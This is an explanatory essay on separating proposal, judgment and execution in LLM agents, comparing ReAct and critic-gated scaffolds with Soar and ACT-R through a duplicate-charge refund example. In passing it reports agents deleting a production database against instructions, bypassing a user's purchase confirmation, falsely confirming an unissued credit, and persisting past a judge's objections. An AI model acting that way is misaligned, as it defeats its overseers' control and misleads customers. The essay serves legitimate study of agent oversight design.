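# Separating proposal, judgment and execution in LLM agents: lessons from Soar, ACT-R and belief-desire-intention systems

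## Proposal, judgment and execution in an LLM agent

An agent has to propose possible actions, choose among them, and carry one out. Before language models, researchers usually built separate mechanisms for these jobs. Most of today's agents rely on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. In the simplest agents, a single response from the model does all three jobs. The older designs, chiefly Soar, ACT-R and the belief-desire-intention family, provide detailed alternatives. It is an open question which of their ways of separating these jobs made agents more dependable or easier to supervise, and which would do the same for an LLM agent.

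### The model and the program around it

An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop, with tools it can call to read or change something outside itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, repeated as often as the task needs. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model picks its own next step, from "workflows", in which programmers fix the sequence of steps in advance.

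The scaffold is an ordinary program around the model that builds its prompts, stores state, runs its tool calls and decides when it stops. Many developers call this program a "harness". Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold" for extras such as memory, but in the broad sense "scaffold" covers both. A scaffold can be small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints the complete loop of a working coding agent in 18 lines. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) expresses an agent's behaviour as a function of two policies, the model's and the scaffold's, so a developer can change the agent without changing the model.

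A tool call is text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Function calling*, the application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a call. The application runs the matching code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another call. The model has no direct access to a bank account or database, so every action exists first as a request. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) treats the model's visible plan and tool call at this stage as a proposal, and adds a safety check before the call is run.

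A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and control mechanisms that store and apply an agent's knowledge in every task. Wray, Kirk and Laird (2025), in *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents*, count more than a hundred such architectures. The closest equivalent in an LLM agent is its scaffold, but developers often write a scaffold for a single product or domain, whereas the designers of Soar and ACT-R intended their architectures for any task.

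### A customer charged twice

The three jobs are easier to tell apart in an example. An online shop has charged a customer $40 twice for one order. Charge A has settled (the money has moved), and charge B is still pending. The shop's support agent can list charges, refund a charge, cancel a charge and write messages. Its rules allow it to cancel a pending charge but not refund it, and require that the customer end up paying exactly once.

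*What are void transactions?*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, lists duplicates among the common reasons for cancelling ("voiding") a payment, and explains that a payment can only be refunded after settlement. This rule is simple enough for code to apply. In the *Decision guide* from Payabli, another payments company, the choice depends mainly on one field in the transaction record. A value of 0 means the payment is pending and should be cancelled, while 1, 2 or 3 means that settlement has begun or finished and the payment should be refunded.

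The agent can reach the right result either by cancelling B, which leaves the customer paying through A, or by refunding A and letting B settle. The second route is permitted but slower: Stripe gives 5 to 10 business days for a refund to clear, while the hold from a cancelled charge disappears in a day or two. Each route is permitted by itself, but if the agent takes both, the customer gets the goods for free. B will not stay pending for long, and if it settles while the agent is still working, the agent can no longer cancel it and should issue a refund instead.

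"Cancel B" is a proposal, a candidate action that has no effect until something accepts it. Judgment is checking B's status, comparing cancelling B with refunding A, and rejecting "refund B" because it breaks the rules. Execution happens when the payment system receives the cancellation and B's record changes. Authority is the power to make that change rather than only suggest it.

Messages count as actions too. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task in which the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, though the agent has no tool that can issue one. An agent that sends the confirmation anyway tells the customer something false in the company's name, and a check that covers only the refund and cancel tools would miss it.

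### How a ReAct loop does all three jobs

The standard pattern for LLM agents comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reason" and "act". At step *t*, an ordinary agent chooses an action *a*ₜ from a set *A* according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), where the context *c*ₜ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. ReAct enlarges the set of actions to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. An item from *L*, called a "thought", does not change anything outside the agent or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where later steps can use it.

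The prompt contains a few worked examples that alternate thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continues the pattern. For question answering, the model could take three actions: search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer, which ended the run.

When this loop handles the duplicate charge, the model lists the charges, then writes a thought saying that A has settled and B is pending, so B should go. It writes a call to cancel B, the scaffold runs the call and appends the result, and the model announces that the problem is solved. Any proposal or judgment happens inside the thought. Nothing requires the model to consider refunding A or to note why it prefers one option. Because the scaffold runs any call it receives, the call serves as proposal, judgment and command to execute. The model also judges its own success, which Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026),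 in *DeReAct*, identify as a second decision that ReAct leaves to the part doing the task.

Sources differ on whether this takes one model call or two. Wray and colleagues describe ReAct as splitting thought and action into separate queries. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* uses a version based on modern function calling, in which the model writes its visible plan, if any, and then emits the structured call. The difference matters little here, because the second query goes to the same model, with the same context plus the thought it has just written, and no other component can reject the result.

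In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues found that their best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, not to the interleaving of reasoning with action. It is therefore doubtful that writing a thought first works as a judgment step. Bad thoughts also mattered little in the original experiments, where agents could search Wikipedia or shop on a simulated site with no real purchases, but the same loop is riskier when an agent can issue refunds.

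### Four ways to separate two jobs

A designer can separate judgment from proposal, or execution from both, by time, information, mechanism or authority.

Separation in time means that proposal, judgment and execution are distinct steps. In the simplest version, the scaffold asks the same model a second question ("is this cancellation right?") before running the call.

Separation in information means that the parts receive different inputs. A judge that reads only the charge records and the proposed call cannot copy a mistake from the agent's earlier guesses about what the customer meant.

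Separation in mechanism means a different model, or plain code, does the second job. A few lines of code that read the settlement field will not fail in the same ways as a language model, but they will also have no information from the conversation.

Separation in authority means that only one part of the agent can change the outside world. If the payment credentials sit behind a gate that opens only for calls the judge has accepted, the model's proposal to "refund B" has no effect unless the judge accepts it.

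Vohra and colleagues built a system with all four. A main model proposes a command, and a smaller model, the critic, evaluates it. The command runs only if the critic accepts it with a confidence of at least 0.7. The main model works with a window of raw history, while the critic gets the command, its stated intent and a summary that a third component rebuilds from tool results, leaving out the main model's unverified reasoning.

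A system can have some of these separations without the others. One example is JevAct, a scaffold described in *Think Before You Act* (2026) that checks selected proposals before running them. Suppose it supervises the support agent, which has already refunded A and now proposes to cancel B, so that the customer would pay nothing. The check comes before the call runs, which is a separation in time. Code inspects the tool records, and a second model, Kev-27B, answers yes-or-no questions about the policy and the conversation, which is a separation in mechanism. If the check flags the call, the scaffold discards it and asks for a revision. Suppose the agent then proposes the same call and the check flags it again, this time with feedback telling the agent to write to the customer instead. JevAct allows only two revisions of such a call and runs the second without a check, so the cancellation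 goes through if the agent proposes it a third time.

So the judge can delay and advise, but the proposer keeps the final authority because it can proceed if it persists. The designers chose this so that a check could never block the agent indefinitely, which is a reasonable concern when the judge sometimes flags correct actions. The judge and the proposer also have nearly the same information, since Kev reads the same policy, conversation and tool results as the agent. In one of the tests, even their mechanisms differ less than they appear to, because the agent runs on Qwen3.8-27B, the model from which Kev was fine-tuned.

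Conversely, a person can have the authority to approve an action without the means to judge it. A shop might require an employee to approve every cancellation but show that employee only the words "cancel charge?" and a button. A written prohibition does not separate proposal, judgment and execution. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of the coding company Replit, whose AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. The instructions were one more input to the model's judgment, and the assistant still had the power to delete.

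### Reliability and oversight

Separating proposal, judgment and execution might improve two things. The first is reliability, meaning that the agent does the task correctly and without invalid steps. An agent that tries to refund B, gets an error and then cancels it reaches the right end state but takes a step its rules forbid. A step can also work technically and still be wrong. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), an agent successfully created a support ticket about a lost package but marked it solved, when the ticket should have stayed on hold until the carrier finished investigating.

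A single good run proves little, because language models vary from one attempt to the next. If an agent succeeds nine times in ten and its runs are independent, it gets three in a row right only about 73% of the time. Researchers therefore often report the share of tasks that an agent solves in every one of several attempts. Consistency alone is not enough, though. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the fraction of successful runs. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds, but it is also 1 for an agent that always fails, such as a support agent that refunds A and cancels B every time.

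The other possible gain is oversight, meaning that a person can see why the agent chose an action and can stop it. ReAct helps somewhat with seeing why. Yao and colleagues show a failing ALFWorld run in which a person deleted one hallucinated sentence from a thought and added hints to another, after which the agent finished the task. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the ReAct pattern does not establish that the written reasoning faithfully explains the computation behind an action. Stopping an action requires a pause between proposal and execution, such as the approval checkpoints that Reid and colleagues describe, and the agent must not be able to bypass it. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent bypassed the user's confirmation and made a purchase.

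### What each kind of evidence can establish

Four kinds of evidence on these separations support different conclusions. A proof covers every run that meets its assumptions. One could prove that a gate which reads the settlement field never lets through a refund of a pending charge, but the proof would not cover cases where the field was out of date or the agent promised the refund in a message. A controlled experiment runs the same model with and without a separation, and can show that the separation caused a difference if nothing else changed. Often other things do change. JevAct adds compiled checks and extra attempts along with its judge, so its results reflect the combined effect, as *Think Before You Act* acknowledges. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, the runtime and the judge that scores them. Field reports,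 like the one about Replit, establish that a failure happens under real conditions, but seldom how often it happens or what another design would have done. Reviews compare designs across a literature and are good at finding gaps. For instance, Wray and colleagues observe that ReAct lacks the explicit commitment step of older architectures and ask whether adding one would improve its results, which only an experiment can answer.

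## Soar: proposing, selecting and applying operators

In Soar, different rules handle proposal, judgment and execution, and a fixed procedure chooses between the proposals. Allen Newell, Paul Rosenbloom and John Laird had a first version running in 1982 and set out the design in detail in *SOAR* (1987). Programmers still use Soar. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Laird reports Soar agents for more than 20 real robots, as well as for simulations and computer games.

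According to the Soar manual, the design is based on the hypothesis that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour consists of selecting operators and applying them to a state. The state is the agent's current representation of its situation, held in working memory as three-part facts such as "charge B, status, pending". An operator is a candidate step that would change the state, such as moving a block or cancelling a charge. If-then rules, called production rules, encode the agent's knowledge of how to act and fire when their conditions match working memory.

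Older rule-based systems picked one rule per cycle and fired it, so the same rule contained both the reasons for an action and the action itself. In Soar, as Laird explains, one set of rules proposes operators, another evaluates them, and a third applies the selected operator. A programmer can therefore forbid refunds of pending charges by adding one rule, without changing the rule that proposes refunds.

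### The decision cycle

Soar repeats a cycle of five phases:

1. **Input.** New data from sensors or other software enters working memory.
2. **Elaboration, proposal and evaluation.** Every rule that matches fires, in parallel. Elaboration rules draw inferences ("A and B are duplicates"), proposal rules suggest operators, and evaluation rules compare the suggestions. One firing can make another rule match, so the firing continues in waves until nothing changes.
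3. **Selection.** A decision procedure reads the evaluations and selects one operator. If it cannot, it declares an impasse.
4. **Application.** Rules that test for the selected operator fire and change working memory.
5. **Output.** Soar sends any commands to the outside world.

Soar selects an operator only after the second phase has settled, so being proposed first gives an operator no advantage, and every rule that counts against a proposal has fired before the choice is made. A ReAct agent has no equivalent point at which all objections have been collected before it chooses an action.

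### How preferences combine

Evaluation rules create preferences, which are short statements about an operator's merits. The decision procedure, not the rules, selects an operator by combining these preferences in a fixed order of eight steps.

| Preference | What a rule asserts with it | What the procedure does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Require | The agent must select this operator to reach its goal | Selects it at once, unless a second operator is also required or this one is also prohibited, in which case there is an impasse |
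| 2. Acceptable | This operator is a candidate | Collects all the candidates |
| 3. Prohibit | The agent cannot reach its goal if it selects this operator | Removes it |
| 4. Reject | This operator is not a candidate | Removes it |
| 5. Better, worse | One operator beats another | Removes every candidate that is worse than another |
| 6. Best | Nothing is better than this operator | If any candidate has this mark, removes those without it |
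| 7. Worst | This operator is a last resort | Removes it if there is an alternative |
| 8. Indifferent, numeric | The choice between operators does not matter, or a number should tilt it | Picks one if all the remaining candidates are mutually indifferent, otherwise declares an impasse |

From the fourth step on, the procedure stops as soon as one candidate is left, and that candidate wins.

The order in which Soar processes preferences affects which operator wins in ways that the preferences' names do not reveal. Both "reject" and "prohibit" remove a candidate, but only "prohibit" blocks a required operator, because the test for required operators comes first and checks only for prohibitions. A ban on refunding pending charges should therefore be a prohibition. Comparisons also take precedence over "best" preferences, so if one rule marks X as better than Y, X beats Y even when another rule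 marks Y as best. The manual acknowledges that this is counter-intuitive, but justifies it by arguing that knowledge about two operators should count for more than knowledge about one.

Soar can adjust numeric preferences by reinforcement learning, raising or lowering them according to the rewards that follow an action. Laird points out that these learned values affect the choice only when the other preferences have failed to settle it. For example, a robot with a hand-written rule against collisions does not have to crash to learn to avoid them.

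Newell and colleagues stress that the decision procedure contains no knowledge of any task. It also relies only on what rules have asserted. If two operators remain and no rule has marked the choice as unimportant, the procedure stops and declares an impasse rather than choosing at random, because not knowing which operator is better is different from knowing that either will do.

The procedure is much less strict when there is only one proposal. If a single rule proposes "refund A" and no rule rejects it, Soar selects that operator without requiring any further support for it. Soar detects a lack of knowledge when proposals compete or when none remains, so it will select a bad operator if that is the only one proposed and no rule exists to reject it. This limits what a designer could gain by copying the procedure into an LLM agent that produces one tool call at a time.

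### Why a proposal leaves nothing behind

Soar gives the products of its rules two kinds of support. The manual calls the first i-support, for "instantiation support". It applies to proposals, evaluations and inferences, which last only while the conditions of the rule that created them still match. For example, if a rule proposes that a robot move forward when its path is clear, Soar removes the proposal once an obstacle appears, and no other rule is needed to cancel it.

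Changes made by applying an operator must be able to outlast the conditions that triggered them. For example, placing block A on block B requires that B be clear, but the placement makes that condition false. If the result lasted only as long as the condition, Soar would undo the move. Changes made by application rules therefore have o-support ("operator support"), which means they persist until another application rule removes them or the state that holds them disappears.

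A programmer cannot label a rule as giving temporary or lasting support, because Soar determines this from the rule's structure. Support is lasting only if the rule tests for the currently selected operator and does not itself propose one, so a lasting change requires that an operator has already been selected. A rule that proposed "cancel B" and also recorded B as cancelled would get temporary support for both.

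Soar reruns the decision procedure after each wave of application rules. If the procedure would no longer choose the selected operator, Soar deselects it and the application phase ends.

These guarantees cover working memory, not the payment system. According to Laird, the output phase sends whatever structures are in the output buffers. If a programmer let an elaboration rule write a cancellation command there, Soar would treat the command as temporary, but it could reach the payment system before Soar removed it. Keeping outside commands in application rules therefore depends partly on the programmer.

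### Impasses and substates

When the decision procedure cannot make progress, Soar creates a substate, a new workspace whose goal is to remove the obstacle. The Soar manual distinguishes five such situations.

In a **tie**, several candidates remain and no preference separates them. Any preference that favours one, removes the others or marks them as indifferent will break the tie.

In a **conflict**, the comparisons contradict each other, as when one rule prefers refunding A to cancelling B and another prefers the reverse. The agent has to require or eliminate one of the operators.

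A **constraint failure** arises when two operators are both required, or when one operator is both required and prohibited. Suppose one rule requires "refund B" because the customer asked for that refund, while another prohibits it because B is pending. Adding preferences can't resolve this conflict. One of the conflicting preferences must be removed, which happens only when the facts behind it change.

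A **state no-change** occurs when no candidate operator is left, either because no rule proposed one or because other rules eliminated every proposal. Processing in the substate must then produce a new operator.

In an **operator no-change**, Soar has selected an operator but cannot finish applying it. Sometimes the outside world is slow, and the agent should wait. In other cases, the operator is too abstract for any single rule to carry out. Laird's example is a robot that is told to fetch an object but has no rule for fetching. In the substate, the robot proposes smaller operators, such as finding the object, going to it and picking it up.

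A substate has its own operators and preferences and runs the same decision cycle, so it can reach impasses and open substates of its own. It can read everything in the states above it. The agent can use a substate to simulate the options, search its long-term memory or ask a person for advice. But a substate has no direct connection to sensors or motors. Laird explains that all contact with the outside world goes through the top state so that reasoning there can monitor it.

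A substate's result is any fact or preference that one of its rules attaches to a higher state. Soar deletes everything else in the substate when the impasse ends. How long a result lasts depends on its role in the higher state. A preference lasts only while the facts it depended on hold, even if the agent took many reasoning steps to produce it.

Early versions of Soar handled changing facts less well. The manual describes a robot that decides in a substate to travel to a distant place, partly because it has enough power. Its power reserves then fail, but the decision is a lasting structure in the substate, so the robot continues the trip. A programmer could write a rule for that case, but would have to foresee every such dependency, and in large systems would miss some. Soar now keeps a list, called the goal dependency set, of the higher-level facts used to create each substate's lasting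 structures. When one of those facts changes, Soar removes the whole substate and starts the reasoning again. Removing only the outdated conclusions would preserve more of the reasoning, but formal and empirical analyses suggested that it would take more computation.

### The duplicate charge in Soar

Suppose a Soar agent handles the customer whom the shop charged twice. Charge A has settled and charge B is pending. In the input phase, the two records enter working memory, and an elaboration rule marks them as duplicates because they are for the same order and amount.

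One rule proposes refunding any charge that has a duplicate. It matches charges A and B, so it proposes "refund A" and "refund B". A second rule proposes cancelling any duplicate that is still pending, which adds "cancel B". An evaluation rule then prohibits "refund B" because charge B is still pending.

The programmer could have built this check into the first rule, so that it proposed only refunds of settled charges. Newell and colleagues describe the same option for a sliding-tile puzzle, where a program can either propose every move and reject the illegal ones or propose only the legal ones. Both versions of the support agent behave the same way, but only the version with the prohibition records the proposal to refund B and the reason for rejecting it.

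The decision procedure finds no required operator, collects the three candidates and removes "refund B". No comparison, best mark or indifference applies to the other two, so they tie.

The substate begins with a list of the tied operators. The agent follows the default method in the 1987 design and creates an evaluation operator for each of them. It has no rule that evaluates a refund directly, so it opens a further substate, copies the charge records there and simulates the outcome. The customer ends up paying once with either operator, but a refund takes days longer than a cancellation. A rule that favours the quicker of two otherwise equal outcomes creates the preference "cancel B is better than refund A" in the top state.

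That preference breaks the tie, so Soar removes the substates and selects "cancel B". An application rule writes the command, and the output phase sends it. While the payment system works on the request, the operator stays selected and the agent waits. The application rule does not fire again, because a rule fires only once for the same match. When B's record changes to "cancelled", only one live charge remains. If the rule for spotting duplicates ignores cancelled charges, Soar then removes the duplicate mark and the proposal to refund A that depends on it, so the agent would not refund A as well.

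### How a chunk stores the lesson

The agent should not have to repeat this comparison for every customer. In Soar, chunking turns a substate's reasoning into a new rule. When a substate produces a result, Soar works backwards from the rule that created it through the rules that supplied that rule's conditions. Soar keeps each higher-state fact it reaches as a condition of the new rule and uses the result as the action. It replaces the particular objects with variables.

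Here the chunk would be roughly this rule: if two charges are duplicates, one settled and one pending, and the proposals are to refund the settled charge and cancel the pending one, and refunds take longer than cancellations, then prefer the cancellation. The next time these conditions hold, the rule fires during the second phase of the cycle, and no tie arises. The rule omits the $40 because no step of the reasoning depended on the amount. Newell and colleagues show the same effect in the tile puzzle, where the agent learns to value any move that puts a tile in its proper place, whatever the tile's number.

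*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the Soar manual's chapter on chunking, calls a chunk correct if it gives exactly the results that the original reasoning would have given. A chunk can meet this standard even if that reasoning was wrong. If the agent had the refund times wrong, a correct chunk would preserve the mistake and apply it faster.

Chunks can also be too broad. If the agent had looked up the processing times in its long-term memory from inside the substate, Soar would treat those times as local to the substate and leave them out of the chunk. The agent would then keep preferring cancellations even after the payment company had made refunds instant. By default, Soar also leaves out the rules that guided the choice of operators within the substate, even though those rules sometimes contain part of the reason the answer was right. It does not learn from reasoning that depended on a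 random or numeric choice, since the same substate might produce a different result next time. Chunking is off unless a programmer turns it on, and learned rules can also slow the agent down.

In the example, the chunk handles only the comparison between "cancel B" and "refund A". The ban on refunding pending charges remains a separate rule that fires each time. Because the procedure applies prohibitions before comparisons, no learned "better" or "best" preference can override the ban. Even a learned requirement would produce a constraint failure rather than a refund.

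### One memory and one author

Soar separates proposal, judgment and execution in time, and it lets only the selected operator make lasting changes. It does much less to separate the information used for proposal and judgment, because both sets of rules match against the same working memory. If the record shows B as pending when B has already settled, one rule proposes a cancellation that can no longer work, another prohibits the refund that is now the right remedy, and the simulation in the substate starts from the same outdated record. These results are consistent with each other, but that is no evidence that they are correct, because they all depend on the same error.

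Judgment can also fail without anyone changing a rule. The prohibition on refunding B holds only while working memory shows B as pending. If the agent keeps its own note of B's status, and a faulty application rule changes that note to "settled", the prohibition disappears. A gate outside the agent that checked B's status independently would still block the refund.

The same programmer normally writes both the proposing and the judging rules, and may overlook the same case in both. Soar even allows a single rule to do both jobs. The manual advises against rules with more than one role, but makes an exception for a rule that proposes an operator and gives it an absolute preference, such as "best". Soar can also add rules through chunking, but it learns them from the agent's existing rules and beliefs.

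### What a rule trace tells an overseer

An overseer can find out why the agent cancelled B by using Soar's *preferences* command, which prints the preferences behind a choice, the names of the rules that created them and the facts those rules matched. For the duplicate charge, it would list three proposals, one prohibition based on the fact that B was pending, and the comparison that favoured cancelling.

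The rules in a Soar trace caused the agent's choice, whereas a ReAct agent's written "thought" may not reflect the computation behind its action. The preferences created by the Soar rules were the decision procedure's only input, so an overseer can work through its eight steps by hand and arrive at the same operator, unless the last step involved chance. They can also test an explanation by deleting a rule and running the case again.

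An agent's rules cannot directly read or alter the information that the architecture keeps about the agent's data, such as which rule produced which fact. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes a "wall" between this information and the data. The Soar user-interface chapter also lists one command that predicts the next operator and another that forces it, so a person can look ahead and intervene before the agent acts.

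Reading a trace still takes work. The programmer chooses the names in it, and Soar attaches no meaning to them. According to the manual, a program could call its blocks "chandeliers" and run just the same. A rule named "prohibit-refund-of-pending-charge" might test the wrong field, and only someone who reads its conditions will notice. Numeric preferences are even harder to interpret, because the trace shows that a rule gave an operator a high value but doesn't explain the history of rewards that the value sums up.

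Learning makes the record shorter and less informative. Before the agent has a chunk, an overseer can follow the comparison of the two outcomes step by step. Afterwards, the overseer sees only one rule firing, which in some agents replaces hundreds. Soar's explainer lets a person browse the firings behind a learned rule, but only if someone asked it to record them.

A trace also contains only the rules that fired. If the programmer had forgotten to include the ban on refunding pending charges, every line in the trace would still be accurate, and an overseer would have to know the shop's rules to see that one was missing.

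## ACT-R: specialised modules and choice by learned utility

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) puts a condition and an action into a single production rule, and chooses between matching rules by a learned number. The psychologist John R. Anderson developed it as a theory of the human mind, written as a program that can perform tasks. It grew out of a 1973 model of human memory. In *ACT-R*, Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) count more than 1,100 publications about it. Laird points out that Soar is mainly meant for building capable AI agents, while ACT-R is mainly meant for modelling how people behave. Some of ACT-R's features, such as forgetting facts it has not used for a while, would therefore be faults in a payments agent.

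### Modules and their buffers

ACT-R consists of modules that each process one kind of information. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes a goal module that tracks the current task, a declarative module that retrieves facts from long-term memory, a visual module that identifies objects and a manual module that controls the hands. Current versions also have an "imaginal" module, a scratch pad, and modules for hearing and for estimating time.

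Each module has one or more buffers, each of which holds only one chunk at a time. A chunk in ACT-R is a small record with labelled slots, such as "charge: B, status: pending". (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.) ACT-R's production rules, called productions, can match only what the buffers currently hold. The declarative module may search thousands of memories at once, but productions can access only the one it retrieves. Anderson and colleagues compare this to human vision, in which people are aware of the object they are attending to and not of everything in view.

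The small buffers make the duplicate charge harder to handle than it is in Soar, where both charge records are in working memory together. An ACT-R agent reading the charges off a screen holds only one at a time in its visual buffer. To compare A with B, it must keep A's details in the imaginal buffer or in declarative memory while it looks at B. Laird notes that ACT-R models constantly store and retrieve intermediate results for this reason, and that developers of real-world applications often add extra buffers. *Cognitive Agent Compilation for Explicit Problem Solver Modeling* (2026) uses the same division of memory with a small language model, building its prompt from a goal, a working memory and retrieved facts.

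### From a production to an action

In each cycle, ACT-R finds the productions whose conditions match the buffers, selects one and fires it, which takes 50 milliseconds of simulated time. Only one production fires at a time, although the modules work in parallel. A production can change a buffer, clear it or send a request to a module. *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2014) states that the modules never communicate with each other directly, and that other productions can fire while a module works on a request.

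If the agent has decided to cancel charge B by pressing a key, a production sends the request, and the manual module prepares and makes the movement. In one model by Anderson and colleagues, a key press takes 250 to 400 milliseconds: 50 for the production to fire, 50 or 200 to prepare the movement, 50 to start it and 100 to complete it.

Because choosing and acting are separate mechanisms, an action can fail after the agent has chosen it. Ritter and colleagues report that a new motor command can overwrite an earlier one, and that too many commands in quick succession can jam the module so that nothing happens. They describe the jam as a quirk of the software, with no counterpart in the theory of human movement. Laird explains that productions can read a module's status, such as "busy" or "failure", but cannot change it. The agent therefore cannot overwrite the report of a failed key press.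 However, a badly written production could record "B cancelled" in the goal buffer anyway. Even a successful key press does not prove that the payment system accepted the cancellation, so the agent has to look at the screen again to find out.

This boundary does not filter actions. The manual module would press the key for "refund B" as readily as for "cancel B", because it has no information about the shop's rules. ACT-R has separate mechanisms for choosing and acting, but no separate authority that approves actions, since any production that fires can send commands to the manual module.

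### How a fact becomes available

A production may depend on a fact from declarative memory, and ACT-R models how quickly and how reliably people recall facts. Each fact has an activation, *A*:

*A* = *B* + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

*B* is the base-level activation, which reflects past use. The sum is a boost from the current context. For each item *j* in the current goal, *W*ⱼ is the attention the item receives and *S*ⱼ is the strength of its association with the fact. An item associated with many facts gives each of them a smaller boost.

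*B* = ln(1/*t*₁ᵈ + 1/*t*₂ᵈ + … + 1/*t*ₙᵈ)

Here *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the times in seconds since each of the agent's *n* uses of the fact, and *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5. Frequent and recent use both raise *B*.

*T* = *F* × exp(−*A*)

*T* is the retrieval time in seconds, *F* is a scaling constant, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Retrieval can also fail. The probability that it succeeds is

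*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*A* − *τ*)/*v*))

where *τ* is a threshold and *v* is the amount of noise in activation, typically 0.4.

Suppose the agent used the fact "pending charges cannot be refunded" 4, 16 and 100 seconds ago. Then *B* = ln(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1), or about −0.16. If the context adds 1.5, *A* is about 1.34. With *F* = 0.35 and *τ* = 0, retrieval takes about 0.09 seconds and succeeds about 97% of the time. If the agent does not use the fact for another hour, *B* falls to −3.0. Retrieval would then take about 1.6 seconds and succeed only about 2% of the time.

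Ritter and colleagues explain that when retrieval fails, a model stops running unless it has another strategy. In the shop, stopping would be safer, because another production that can issue a refund without the forgotten fact may fire instead.

### Choosing by utility

When several productions match, ACT-R adds random noise to the utility of each and fires the one with the highest total. Nagashima, Morita and Takeuchi (2024), in *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture*, give the resulting probabilities:

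*P*(*i*) = exp(*U*ᵢ/(√2 *s*)) / Σⱼ exp(*U*ⱼ/(√2 *s*))

*P*(*i*) is the probability that production *i* fires, *U*ᵢ is its utility, *s* sets the amount of noise, and the sum runs over every matching production *j*, including *i*. In *Performance*, Anderson, Lebiere and Lovett give the noise on each utility a variance of π²*s*²/3. A choice between two productions depends on the difference between their noisy utilities. That difference has twice the variance of either utility, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large.

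Suppose "refund settled charge" has a utility of 10, "cancel pending charge" has a utility of 8, and *s* = 1. The formula then gives the agent about an 80% chance of choosing the refund, which is the slower remedy.

Utilities change with reward:

*U*ᵢ(*n*) = *U*ᵢ(*n* − 1) + *α*[*R*ᵢ(*n*) − *U*ᵢ(*n* − 1)]

*U*ᵢ(*n*) is the utility of production *i* after its *n*th update, *α* is the learning rate and *R*ᵢ(*n*) is the effective reward. *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial, gives 0.2 as the default for *α*. The effective reward is the reward minus the time in seconds since ACT-R selected the production, so quicker routes to success receive a higher effective reward.

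If the agent chooses to cancel B and a reward of 15 arrives one second later, the effective reward is 14. The utility of cancelling rises to 8 + 0.2 × (14 − 8) = 9.2, which cuts the probability of choosing the refund from 80% to about 64%. Another effective reward of 14 would raise the utility of cancelling to 10.16, making it slightly more likely to be chosen than the refund. With many such rewards, that utility would approach 14, but if the refund's utility stayed at 10, the agent would still choose the refund about 6% of the time.

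The reward usually comes from inside the agent. Gall and Frühwirth describe special productions that recognise success, as the programmer defined it, and trigger the reward. ACT-R then updates every production that has fired since the previous reward. If the programmer rewards the agent whenever a customer writes "thank you", an agent that refunds A and also cancels B will probably be rewarded, and both steps will gain utility even though the customer has now paid nothing. The quality of learning is limited by the test for success, which uses the same buffers as the productions it rewards.

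### A judgment with no vetoes and no reasons

Unlike Soar's evaluation rules, an ACT-R production cannot count for or against another production. Matching a production in effect proposes it, and the only judgment is a comparison of the matching productions' utilities.

A low utility makes an action rare but does not forbid it. Suppose a programmer adds a third production, "refund pending charge", with a utility of 0. With the original two at 10 and 8, the formula implies that it would fire roughly once in 1,500 choices. A shop with 10,000 duplicate charges could expect about seven attempts at a refund that its rules prohibit. *Hybrid framework of fatigue* describes a threshold that filters out productions with low utility, but it applies to every production, so it cannot block only refunds of pending charges.

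The programmer can enforce a firm ban through a production's conditions. If a refund production matches only settled charges, no reward can make it fire for a pending one, unless the programmer has switched on partial matching, which accepts inexact matches. But every production that can request a refund needs the same condition. If the programmer omits it from one, no other rule can catch the mistake, whereas a single prohibition in Soar covers every rule that proposes the refund.

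ACT-R also has no equivalent of Soar's tie. When two utilities are equal or nearly equal, the noise determines which production fires. Laird observes that ACT-R does not report the status of this choice in any buffer, so the agent cannot notice that the choice was close and look for more information. A modeller who wants that behaviour has to write it. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT to convert a simple counting program from Soar to ACT-R, and the conversion often needed additional productions for control steps that Soar handles automatically.

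The bigger loss for an overseer is that a utility doesn't include reasons. ACT-R's output trace shows that the refund had a utility of 10 and the cancellation 8, but not why. Earlier versions of ACT-R revealed a little more. They calculated utility as *PG* − *C*, where *P* is the estimated probability that the production leads to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal and *C* is the expected cost, usually in time. With *G* at its usual value of 20, a refund that worked 90% of the time with a *C* of 8 and one that worked 60% of the time with a *C* of 2 would both have a utility of 10. A manager might accept the slow refund and ban the unreliable one. The old version stored *P* and *C* separately, so an overseer could see this difference, but the current version stores only the total.

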